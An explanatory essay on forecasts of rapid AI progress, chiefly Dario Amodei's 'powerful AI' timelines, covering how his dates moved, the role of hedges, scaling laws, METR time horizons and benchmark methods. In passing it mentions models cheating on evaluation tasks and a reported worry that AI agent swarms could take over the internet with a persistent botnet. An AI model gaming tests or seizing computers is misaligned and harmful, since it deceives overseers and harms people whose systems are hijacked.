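# Forecasts of rapid AI progress from trends and from lab leaders, and how far to trust them

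## What these forecasts say and the ideas they use

Forecasts of rapid AI progress are predictions that AI systems will soon, often within a few years, do most intellectual work better than the best human experts. Some of the most quoted come from lab leaders, the heads and senior scientists of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Research groups, survey teams and forecasting websites also publish forecasts. The predicted dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different things.

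Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the best-known description of where AI progress is heading: "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase comes from his October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). The essay describes the five to ten years after very capable AI arrives, so he had to define the kind of AI that would mark the start of that period. He calls this "powerful AI" and dislikes the more common term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

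### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model with a certain set of properties. He thinks it will probably resemble today's large language models, though it could have a different architecture or consist of several models working together.

To count as one of Amodei's geniuses, a model has to be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", which include biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples of what it could do are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, so the comparison can only be a rough way to describe the top of a profession. "Most" is also imprecise, so it would be hard to say whether a model that outdid every living mathematician but wrote dull novels would qualify.

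Amodei also requires the model to have every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people, and it must do all of this better than the most capable humans. An assistant that books flights only as reliably as a competent secretary would not meet this standard, even though it has the tools.

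Autonomy means that the model can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. A model that gives brilliant answers but needs a person to step in every half hour does not qualify. The definition does not require a body, so clumsy household robots are not evidence against the claim. The model can, however, operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might in theory design its own.

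The model absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A forty-hour week of desk work would take it four hours at the low end of that range and 24 minutes at the high end. Amodei notes that the physical world and other software may slow it down, so a two-week cell culture would still take two weeks.

The last property is the number of copies. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, which work on separate tasks or together, perhaps with some groups specialised by further training. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work in an hour as ten million people, provided the work can be divided that way. The number of copies depends more on chips and electricity than on how clever the model is, so a genius-level model could exist without enough of either to run millions of copies.

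Amodei has kept to this definition. He repeated it in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. This picture is less precise than the definition, since he describes AI in a single sentence as both running hundreds of times faster than humans and taking ten cognitive actions for every human one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, Amodei (2026) still used both names for the same thing. All three essays attach dates to it, and the steady definition makes those dates easier to check, because a forecaster who keeps his definition cannot quietly count a weaker system as meeting the forecast.

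Other people use different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects the competing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Some surveys ask about machines that match an ordinary worker in most occupations. The definition closest to Amodei's is "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two people can therefore both predict AGI by 2030 when one means AI that matches ordinary workers and the other means AI that at least matches the best professionals.

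### What AI can do, how widely people use it, and what it changes

Forecasts that share a definition can still concern different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

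Amodei's predictions include an example of each. His prediction that a country of geniuses will exist is about capability, and it could come true even if the AI had no customers. His 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months is about use. In his 2024 essay, he made a prediction about effects on science, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

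Listeners easily confuse one kind of claim with another. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei complained that people had taken his remark about code to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He set out a series of steps to keep such claims apart. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, and then all of them. Next it does 90% and then 100% of an engineer's present tasks, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. A 90% fall in demand for engineers comes only after that, because people whose old tasks have gone may find new ones. Patel had good reason to press the point, because compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the code that a computer runs, and nobody treats that as a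 measure of productivity.

The length of the gaps between these stages is disputed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after manufacturers began to adopt electricity. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. Amodei expects a fast exponential rise in capability, followed by a second fast exponential as the technology spreads through the economy. That spread takes time because companies have to clear legal review, change security permissions and rewrite old software.

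Patel doubts this explanation. He argues that adopting AI ought to be easier than hiring people, which companies do all the time, because an AI can read a company's entire message archive in minutes and an employer can copy a model that has already proved itself. If companies still hesitate, perhaps the models cannot do the job. Amodei replies that large enterprises adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months later than start-ups do, even though any developer can set it up easily. His example shows that some of the delay has nothing to do with capability, but not how much, so we cannot judge what the models can do from slow adoption alone.

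Amodei used this distinction to explain Anthropic's relatively cautious spending (Fortune, 2026). He said that he was confident of the technical milestone but less sure how many years later the revenue would follow, and that a small miscalculation could ruin the company.

### Who makes the forecasts, and how

Lab leaders reason largely from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that link a model's performance to the resources used in training, and from what they see in unreleased models. They also sell the product, and Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that spend the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about dates, so their spending is not independent evidence that they are sincere. Fear that a competitor will develop advanced AI first could also drive the spending.

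METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI systems on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times paid human professionals on most of the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's staff run each task six times and check suspicious successes by hand for cheating. The time horizons describe existing models, so forecasting from them requires extending the trend into the future.

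The AI Index, a yearly publication of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the broadest compilation of AI results. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on technical performance, the economy and science, which helps distinguish what AI can do from how it is used and what effects it has. Stanford HAI takes scores from leaderboards and from companies, and the chapter on capability, *Technical Performance* (2026), states that the institute assumes the companies' figures are accurate.

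Epoch AI, a research organisation, also compiles data, and it combines scores from 41 tests into a capability index that gives each model a single number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and DeepMind staff helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently. Epoch AI supplies data to Stanford, so when the two agree, they may not be independent sources of evidence.

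Scenario writers start from assumptions and work out a course of events. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves. The project backs its stories with calculations. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts dates for milestones such as the "Automated Coder" (full automation of coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how far the date moves. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model estimated when there would be enough computing power to match the human brain, and Sarma and colleagues observe that modest changes in its biological estimates shift the answer by decades.

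Expert surveys ask hundreds or thousands of AI specialists when they expect an event, or how probable it is by a given year. Respondents know the technology, but they have no track record on questions that haven't been answered yet, and their dates change greatly with the wording. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool predictions from anyone who wants to take part, and reward accuracy through scores or market prices. They need resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance for judging a prediction right or wrong. Metaculus has been well calibrated on short, well-specified questions, meaning that events to which its users jointly give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But platforms have to define "AGI" more narrowly before they can use it, and a narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes their dates earlier.

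### Growth, error and benchmarks

Nearly all these forecasters speak of exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at 10 and doubles every six months, it reaches 20 after half a year, 40 after a year and 640 after three years. Adding 10 every six months would give only 70 after three years. The value after a time t is the starting value times 2 raised to the power t/d, where d is the doubling time. A small error in d therefore causes a forecast error that grows over time. If the doubling time were nine months instead of six, the quantity would reach 160 after three years, a quarter as much.

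People use "exponential" more loosely in everyday talk about AI. Amodei describes "the exponential" as progress from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student and then to professional work. These levels are ranked but have no unit, so nobody can say whether a doctorate is twice a bachelor's degree or ten times. Doubling can be calculated only after someone has chosen a quantity to measure.

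Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the doubling time. But the axis also makes large differences look small. If each tenfold step takes up two centimetres, a factor of two takes up only six millimetres, so a point slightly off the line may be half or twice the value on the line.

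Measurements also have error, which researchers commonly express as a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. Its success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. If it solved 240 of 400 tasks, also 60%, the range would narrow to about 55% to 65%, because four times the data halves the error.

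There is no simple formula for more complicated quantities. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) use a "bootstrap" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons. They redraw the tasks and attempts at random from their own data many times, recompute the result each time and report the range that holds the middle 95%. More tasks help narrow this range too. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of very long ones, the upper end of the interval for one model fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For an estimate of five hours, the upper end would fall from 22 hours to eleven and a half. Intervals of this kind don't cover the possibility that the tasks are the wrong ones. If all the tasks are tidier than real work, adding more tidy tasks narrows the range but leaves the estimate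 misleading.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. It is saturated when the best models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with over 12,000 multiple-choice questions, was close to that point in early 2026. According to Stanford HAI, the top fifteen models all scored between 87% and about 91%. Because no score can exceed 100%, a chart of the best score has to flatten from there, however fast the models improve.

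Capability indices get around this ceiling by combining scores from different tests. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 90% on an easy test, while B scores 20% and model C 60% on a hard one. A and C took no test in common, but B took both, so a statistical model can place all three on one scale.

### Judging a forecast step by step

To judge a claim such as Amodei's, a reader first has to fix its wording and date so that events could prove it wrong, and then find out how the forecaster arrived at the date. The next steps are to gather the trend data, extend the trend with an estimate of the error, and consider whether the trend will change. The reader should also check how far success on tests carries over to real work and how accurate the forecaster's earlier predictions were, before putting a probability on the date.

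## Turning a lab leader's statement into a claim that can be checked

Most people see a forecast like Amodei's in a headline, so the first step is to find what he wrote or said himself. The reader then writes down the capability, the date, the probability, any conditions, and what would count as failure. If the forecaster left one of these out, "not stated" is a better entry than a guess. The reader also converts relative dates, such as "in one to two years", to calendar dates, counting from the day of the statement.

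### Finding the original words

In an interview with the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei said he did not know exactly when AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything, or "if it'll be 2027", as Windows Central quotes him. He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". News outlets dated this forecast in three different ways. The headline of ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* had AI smarter than humans "as of 2027". The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) made 2027 the latest date, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* (2025) put the event "shortly after 2027", which is the fairest of the three. The Express Tribune also changed the capability to outperforming humans in nearly all economically valuable work. Direct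 quotations can mislead too, as ITdaily's leaves out the sentence in which Amodei calls a longer wait plausible.

Anthropic's own staff made a bigger change. In his October 2024 essay, Amodei had written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. On 6 March 2025, in response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But on the web page summarising this submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the statement to the October 2024 essay, where 2026 was only the earliest date.

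In the February 2026 interview, Patel put the firmer version to Amodei as Anthropic's prediction, and Amodei did not object. He recalled saying in the essay that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", and called this a hunch that might be off by a year or two. The essay, written sixteen months earlier, had given 2026 as the earliest date, but Amodei now remembered it as the expected one.

### Amodei's statements in order

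The table below covers October 2024 to June 2026. It includes Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from the same month as the Davos interview, because he gave a firmer date in the essay than he gave the newspaper. It also includes Anthropic's published statement following the February 2025 AI summit in Paris.

| Statement | Wording | Calendar date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
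| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest | Not stated | None |
| Davos interview in Windows Central, January 2025 | "I don't know if it'll be 2027" | Around 2027 or somewhat later | Not stated | None |
| Amodei, export controls essay, January 2025 | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 | "Most likely" | Millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars |
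| Anthropic, Paris summit, February 2025 | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | End of 2027; end of 2030 | "Possibly"; "almost certainly" | None |
| Anthropic, White House submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | Not stated | Current research trajectories |
| Amodei, essay, January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 to January 2028; the "next few" years | "Decent chance"; "very strong chance" | None for these dates, though a stronger sentence depends on the exponential continuing |
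| Interview with Patel, February 2026 | "more like one to two, maybe more like one to three" | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029; February 2036 | About 50%; at least 90% | None |
| Amodei, essay, June 2026 | "If these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 | "Likely" | The scaling laws continue |

The capability being forecast varies more than the phrase "country of geniuses" suggests. Amodei's essays of October 2024 and January 2026 share one definition, but both of his January 2025 statements concern AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. A system could reach that level and still be a worse biologist than a Nobel laureate, but Amodei treats such systems as "countries of geniuses" in the export controls essay. The March 2025 White House submission describes abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, whereas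 Amodei's definition requires the AI to be smarter. The submission also leaves out the speed and the millions of copies that are part of the definition. Both differences make its forecast easier to satisfy than one that uses the essay's definition.

Few of these entries contain a number. "Decent chance" could mean 30% to one reader and 60% to another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, but Amodei has not adopted that scale. The numbers he does give also vary somewhat. In the Patel interview, he puts the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, and later says "99%, 95%".

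### How far the date has moved

To see whether Amodei's forecast has slipped, we have to compare his expected dates, not his earliest ones. The January 2025 export controls essay, the Patel interview and the June 2026 essay come closest to giving an expected date. The midpoint of the range in the export controls essay is the start of January 2027. For the interview it is August 2027, or February 2028 if we take the longer range of one to three years. For the June 2026 essay it is December 2027. The expected date has therefore moved later by 7 to 13 months, while 17 months passed between the first and last statements.

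These midpoints are crude, since a "most likely" range can have less than a 50% chance of being right. Part of the slip may come from the change of milestone, because the January 2025 milestone was lower. A slip of about a year is also within the margin of error Amodei allowed for in the interview.

A forecast's date can move unnoticed when the wording stays the same. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that, as he had said in the earlier essay, powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. In October 2024 that was a fair description of a date in 2026. By January 2026 it meant 2027 at the earliest, so he had moved the date by about a year while appearing to repeat himself. "A year or two" appears again in the June essay, five months later. A forecaster can keep promising something in one to two years for a decade, and converting each statement to calendar dates shows how far the forecast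 has moved.

In Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and asked if he stood by it. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that he did not think this would turn out to be "that far off". He said he could easily see such a model taking a few years, but could hardly see it taking longer. The Forum produced the transcript by speech recognition and advises readers to check it against the audio, which matters when a quotation's meaning depends on a word like "could".

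### What hedges do

"Could" and "as early as" set an earliest date, which is almost impossible to prove wrong. Only an arrival before 2026 would have contradicted the October 2024 sentence. If powerful AI arrived in 2040, someone could still argue that it could have come in 2026. An earliest date is useful to people who have to prepare for the worst case, but it is little help in estimating when powerful AI will arrive.

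News reports often turn a possible early date into an expected one. After the March 2025 submission, Semafor wrote that Amodei "expects powerful AI systems will reach consumers as early as next year". That wording keeps the early date but adds an expectation, and it refers to when the public will get a system rather than when one will exist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the January 2026 essay as stating a strong belief that "within a year or two, we will face" a country of geniuses, though Amodei had given that date only a decent chance. Fortune (2026) kept his meaning by writing that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years".

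The word "if" makes a claim conditional. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, the wait for AI that outdoes people at virtually everything "cannot possibly be more than a few years". He is certain only about what follows if the trend continues, and he calls its continuation "not certain". When The Decoder reported the June essay, it left out the condition and weakened "likely" to "could", writing that we "could see" powerful AI within one to two years.

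A condition also changes the probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the scaling laws hold for two more years. The reader takes "likely" to mean a 70% chance of powerful AI by mid-2028 if the laws hold, and gives it a 10% chance if they fail. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%, compared with 70% if the reader ignored the condition.

The condition also needs its own test, separate from the prediction. Otherwise, if powerful AI fails to appear, a defender can say that the exponential must have stopped, and the forecast can never be shown wrong. METR's time horizon would be a fair measure, since Amodei cites it in the January 2026 essay as evidence of progress. The condition could then be that the time horizon keeps doubling at least as fast as it did in the two years before the forecast.

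A forecast can depend on unstated conditions. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). He said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to improve itself, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that development should slow. If the companies slow down and 2028 passes without a country of geniuses, critics will call the forecast wrong and Amodei can answer that people took his advice. Both sides would do better to agree now on how to treat the forecast in that case. They could decide, for example, that it lapses if the leading developers stop training larger models for six months or more.

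In the same September statement, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is an earliest date for one dangerous ability, and it doesn't revise his date for powerful AI. The passage in the January essay about a country of geniuses appearing in about 2027 doesn't revise it either, because it is a thought experiment and doesn't commit its author to a date.

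### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

In October 2025 Altman announced OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might fail to reach them. A goal is weaker than a forecast, because a company can sensibly aim for something it has a 30% chance of achieving. Both milestones also concern a single occupation, so an automated AI researcher might meet the goal and still be useless at biology or at writing novels. The dates are precise, but "intern" is vague enough that two people could examine the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

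Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a broader milestone. At the January 2026 session in Davos, Minton Beddoes summed up his earlier forecast as a 50% chance, by the end of the decade, of a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Requiring all of these capabilities makes the milestone hard to meet. He thinks today's systems cannot yet come up with a new question or theory, which he considers much harder than solving an existing problem, and that one or two ingredients may be missing. Amodei's milestone requires superiority only in "most relevant fields", so a system that is weak in one kind of thinking might meet it but not Hassabis's.

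Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, said at the same Davos meeting that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. His dates are the most specific of the four men's, but his forecast is the hardest to check because he named no fields or tasks and "smarter" has no unit.

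Lab leaders' forecasts differ partly because they are predicting different things. Musk looks the most optimistic and Hassabis the most cautious if we compare only the years, and some of that difference is real. But Altman's automated researcher could arrive on time in March 2028 without contradicting Hassabis, because it would not need most of the abilities Hassabis has in mind.

### Criteria for powerful AI

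Amodei's definition describes properties but includes no tests for them. The criteria below are one attempt to supply those tests. Another reader could reasonably choose different thresholds, provided they do so before the predicted date.

| Property | What would satisfy it | Observable from outside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields | In at least four of the five fields Amodei names, judges who do not know the author prefer the model's work on new problems to that of top prize winners more than half the time | Yes, if outsiders can use the model; published proofs and designs give partial evidence before then |
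| All the interfaces of a remote worker | Using a screen, keyboard and ordinary accounts, the model beats leading specialists at varied jobs such as editing video, ordering materials and directing an experiment | Yes, with access |
| Autonomy | It completes at least 80% of projects that take a skilled professional two weeks, with no help beyond answers to its own questions | Yes, with access, though the tests are slow and expensive |
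| Control of physical equipment | It runs an experiment lasting several days in an unfamiliar automated laboratory | Yes, if an independent laboratory takes part |
| Speed | It does desk work at least ten times as fast as an expert, not counting waits for other software or the physical world | Partly: users can time the released version, but the developer may have a faster one |
| Millions of copies | The computers that trained it could run at least a million copies at that speed | No: outsiders can estimate chips and electricity, but not how much computing each copy needs |
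| Copies that work together | A thousand copies finish a project too large for one copy, without human managers | Partly: outsiders can judge the result, but need records to know how much people helped |

One system has to satisfy all seven conditions at the same time. Without this rule, someone defending the forecast could combine one company's model that excels at mathematics with another company's fast but mediocre model. The definition allows several models working together, so a single developer's group of models would count as one system.

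The table omits economic statistics because the forecast is about AI's capability, not its effects. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, Amodei predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, but says that AI more capable than everyone may be only one to two years away. Low unemployment in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence against the capability forecast.

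With these criteria, the June 2026 sentence can be restated as a claim that can be checked: if METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its earlier pace until June 2028, and the leading developers do not pause, there is at least a 66% chance that one system will meet all seven criteria by 30 June 2028. Amodei has not agreed to this version. He might object to the 66% or to a test that depends on the taste of literary judges, and it would be useful to know which.

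What counts as a failed forecast depends on the probability it gave. A single outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, so his hunch in the interview about one to three years can only be scored together with his other predictions. The more confident statements have deadlines. The forecast on Anthropic's website, worded as "we expect", has a deadline of early 2027. In the introduction to its White House submission, Anthropic wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. The Paris statement, which says "almost certainly", has a deadline of the end of 2030. If those last two dates pass with no such system, it will be hard to blame bad luck.

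### When the system exists but nobody outside can use it

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI will exist, but a company may finish such a system months before selling it, or never sell it. The company might want more time for safety tests, prefer to use the model for its own research, or lack the chips to serve customers. Outsiders would then be unable to apply most of the criteria in the table.

Amodei thinks a country of geniuses could not be kept secret. When Patel raised the possibility that AI companies might already be close to AGI, Amodei answered that if such a country existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. He was clear that it did not exist in February 2026. His answer is plausible for the complete system, since millions of copies working at many times human speed should produce discoveries in several fields at once and use a great deal of electricity. It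 is less convincing for a new model that a company is still testing with a few hundred copies. That model might have every intellectual ability in the definition without producing any sign that an outsider could recognise.

One solution is to judge the forecast by the date of public release. This is simple, but it counts against a forecaster who was right about the technology if the company delayed release out of caution. Relying on the developer's word can make a wrong forecast look right, because a company that is raising money or recruiting gains from saying that it has reached the milestone, though one that fears regulation may gain from denying it.

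A better rule still judges the forecast by whether the system existed by the deadline, but allows time for the evidence to come out. The judges could wait a year after the deadline and accept proof such as dated training records that an outside auditor has checked, or results from independent testers the company let in. The model can also take its examinations late, as long as the records show that the company has not changed it since the deadline. If no such proof appears within the year, the forecast counts as wrong. This will occasionally be unfair to a company that built the system in secret, but the company can publish its proof at any time.

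## How developers arrive at their dates

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the timing of powerful AI deserves its own essay, and explained his view only briefly. Readers have to piece together the rest from his June 2026 essay and his interview with Patel.

The underlying idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. These are computing power (or "compute"), the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and numerical stability. He told Patel that he still believes this. His argument for a near date has five steps:

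1. Companies will keep increasing the compute they use for training. Past growth is measured, but future growth is a projection.
2. More compute reliably lowers a model's error in predicting text. Researchers have measured this over the range of compute they have tried.
3. Lower error brings broader skill. Researchers have seen this happen many times, but they have no formula for which skill appears when.
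4. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, now brings similar gains. Companies have measured this, mostly without publishing the results.
5. A few more years of the same will therefore bring models to expert level in nearly every field. This is an inference.

Even the projection of compute is uncertain, because growth in compute depends partly on the AI progress it is supposed to produce. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that the figure roughly triples each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Investors will pay that much only if AI earns a great deal in the meantime. Amodei accepts that the tripling has to end at some point, because he expects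 AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10% to 20% a year, which is far too little to sustain it.

### What the scaling law measures

Both of Amodei's 2026 essays link to the paper that made scaling laws famous, which he helped write while he was at OpenAI. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it had not seen. They found that the error followed a simple formula:

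L(C) = (C0/C)^a

L is the prediction error, which researchers call the loss, and C is the compute used in training. C0 is a constant, and the exponent a is about 0.05 when developers choose the best model size for their compute and have enough data. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. The table shows what would happen to such a model if its developers kept multiplying its compute by ten.

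| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 16.8% |
| 100 times | 1.59 | 20.4% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24.3% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute requires adding ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by a little less. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If compute tripled every year, the loss would fall by about 5% a year and take more than twelve years to halve. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

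In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". The formula that Kaplan and colleagues published describes an error, called the loss, that shrinks ever more slowly as compute grows. It contains no measure of cognitive capability, so it does not predict such an increase. That would take a second formula linking the loss to capability, in some unit that can double, and Kaplan and colleagues did not provide one.

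The difference matters for his forecast that powerful AI will probably arrive if these laws hold for another one or two years. If compute triples each year, it will grow ninefold in two years, which lowers the loss by about 10%. Better training methods work like extra compute, so the loss could fall further. Even so, the forecast assumes that a modest further improvement in prediction, together with reinforcement learning, is enough to get from the models of mid-2026 to a country of geniuses. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

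A small fall in error can have large effects, which is the best reason to take the leap seriously. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.5% it will finish 61% of the time, and the longest task it has an even chance of finishing doubles from 69 steps to 138. If the rate of mistakes kept halving at regular intervals, that length would grow exponentially. But mistakes per step are not the same as the loss, and real workers notice and correct many of their mistakes. Researchers cannot derive the growth in task length from the scaling law, so they have to measure it, as METR does with its time horizons.

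### From lower error to expert skill

Amodei's further evidence is mostly a record of what models have learned to do. In the January essay he describes a broader scaling law than the 2020 paper's, in which AI gets "predictably better" at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as compute and the number of training tasks increase. In the June essay he points out that four years earlier AI could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. He reports similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation. He also cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks and defence convinced him that AI has become a tool of national strategic importance.

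These gains are real, and they support the claim that lower error and more training bring broader skill. But they don't show how much further the models have to go. A reader who accepts every item could still think going from very good to better than a Nobel laureate will take two years or fifteen.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning to spread from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, by analogy with earlier models. He told Patel that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, a crude form of regression that nobody had trained it to perform.

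He also said that scores in reinforcement learning are "log-linear" in the length of training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If a tenfold increase adds ten points to a test score, then tripling the training every year adds just under five points a year. That progress is linear, and it becomes exponential only if some other quantity, such as the length of task, grows faster than the score. Amodei relies on these diminishing returns to explain why a company should not put all its compute into research. Raising the share from 50% to 70% would make the training run only 1.4 times as large, which by the 2020 formula would cut the loss by less than 2%.

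Patel raised two objections to the final inference. One comes from his interview with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who doubts that language models are the right approach. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with a human ability to learn would not need billions of dollars of special training to use a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that there is a puzzle, since models read trillions of tokens and people do not. He thinks it probably doesn't matter, because people start life with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts from random numbers.

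Patel's other objection concerns learning on the job. His human video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences, and he can't teach a model the same way. Amodei answered that a model can take in a million tokens at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read, and that this may be enough for a country of geniuses. But he added, "I don't know for sure". He also saw a good chance that developers would solve lasting on-the-job learning within a year or two, though no trend line supports this part of his forecast.

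Amodei's own doubts are about tasks whose results are hard to check. He split the 10% chance that no country of geniuses appears within ten years evenly between two possibilities. One is a disaster, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other is that models master verifiable tasks, such as programming, but do not fully carry that skill over to planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel suspected that Amodei's emphasis on verification meant he doubted that the models generalise. Amodei replied that they already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to those that are hard to check.

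Seeing his evidence would help, because his definition of powerful AI includes both writing extremely good novels and doing biology beyond the level of a Nobel laureate. Five per cent seems low for a gap that the public data barely cover.

None of the five steps includes a year. Nobody knows what loss, or how much reinforcement learning, corresponds to the ability of a Nobel laureate. Amodei gets his date by assuming that models will keep improving about as fast as they did between high school and doctorate level. Only the date for running millions of copies comes from a calculation. He notes that the chip clusters projected for about 2027 would be large enough to run that many.

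### What insiders can see

Lab leaders might have better evidence than the public. Patel said that researchers had published scaling laws for ordinary training but none for reinforcement learning. Amodei answered that other companies had published log-linear results for mathematics contests, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across many kinds of tasks. Outsiders can check the published contest results but must rely on his account of Anthropic's. METR's study inside Anthropic gives them only a partial view, because the published version has redactions.

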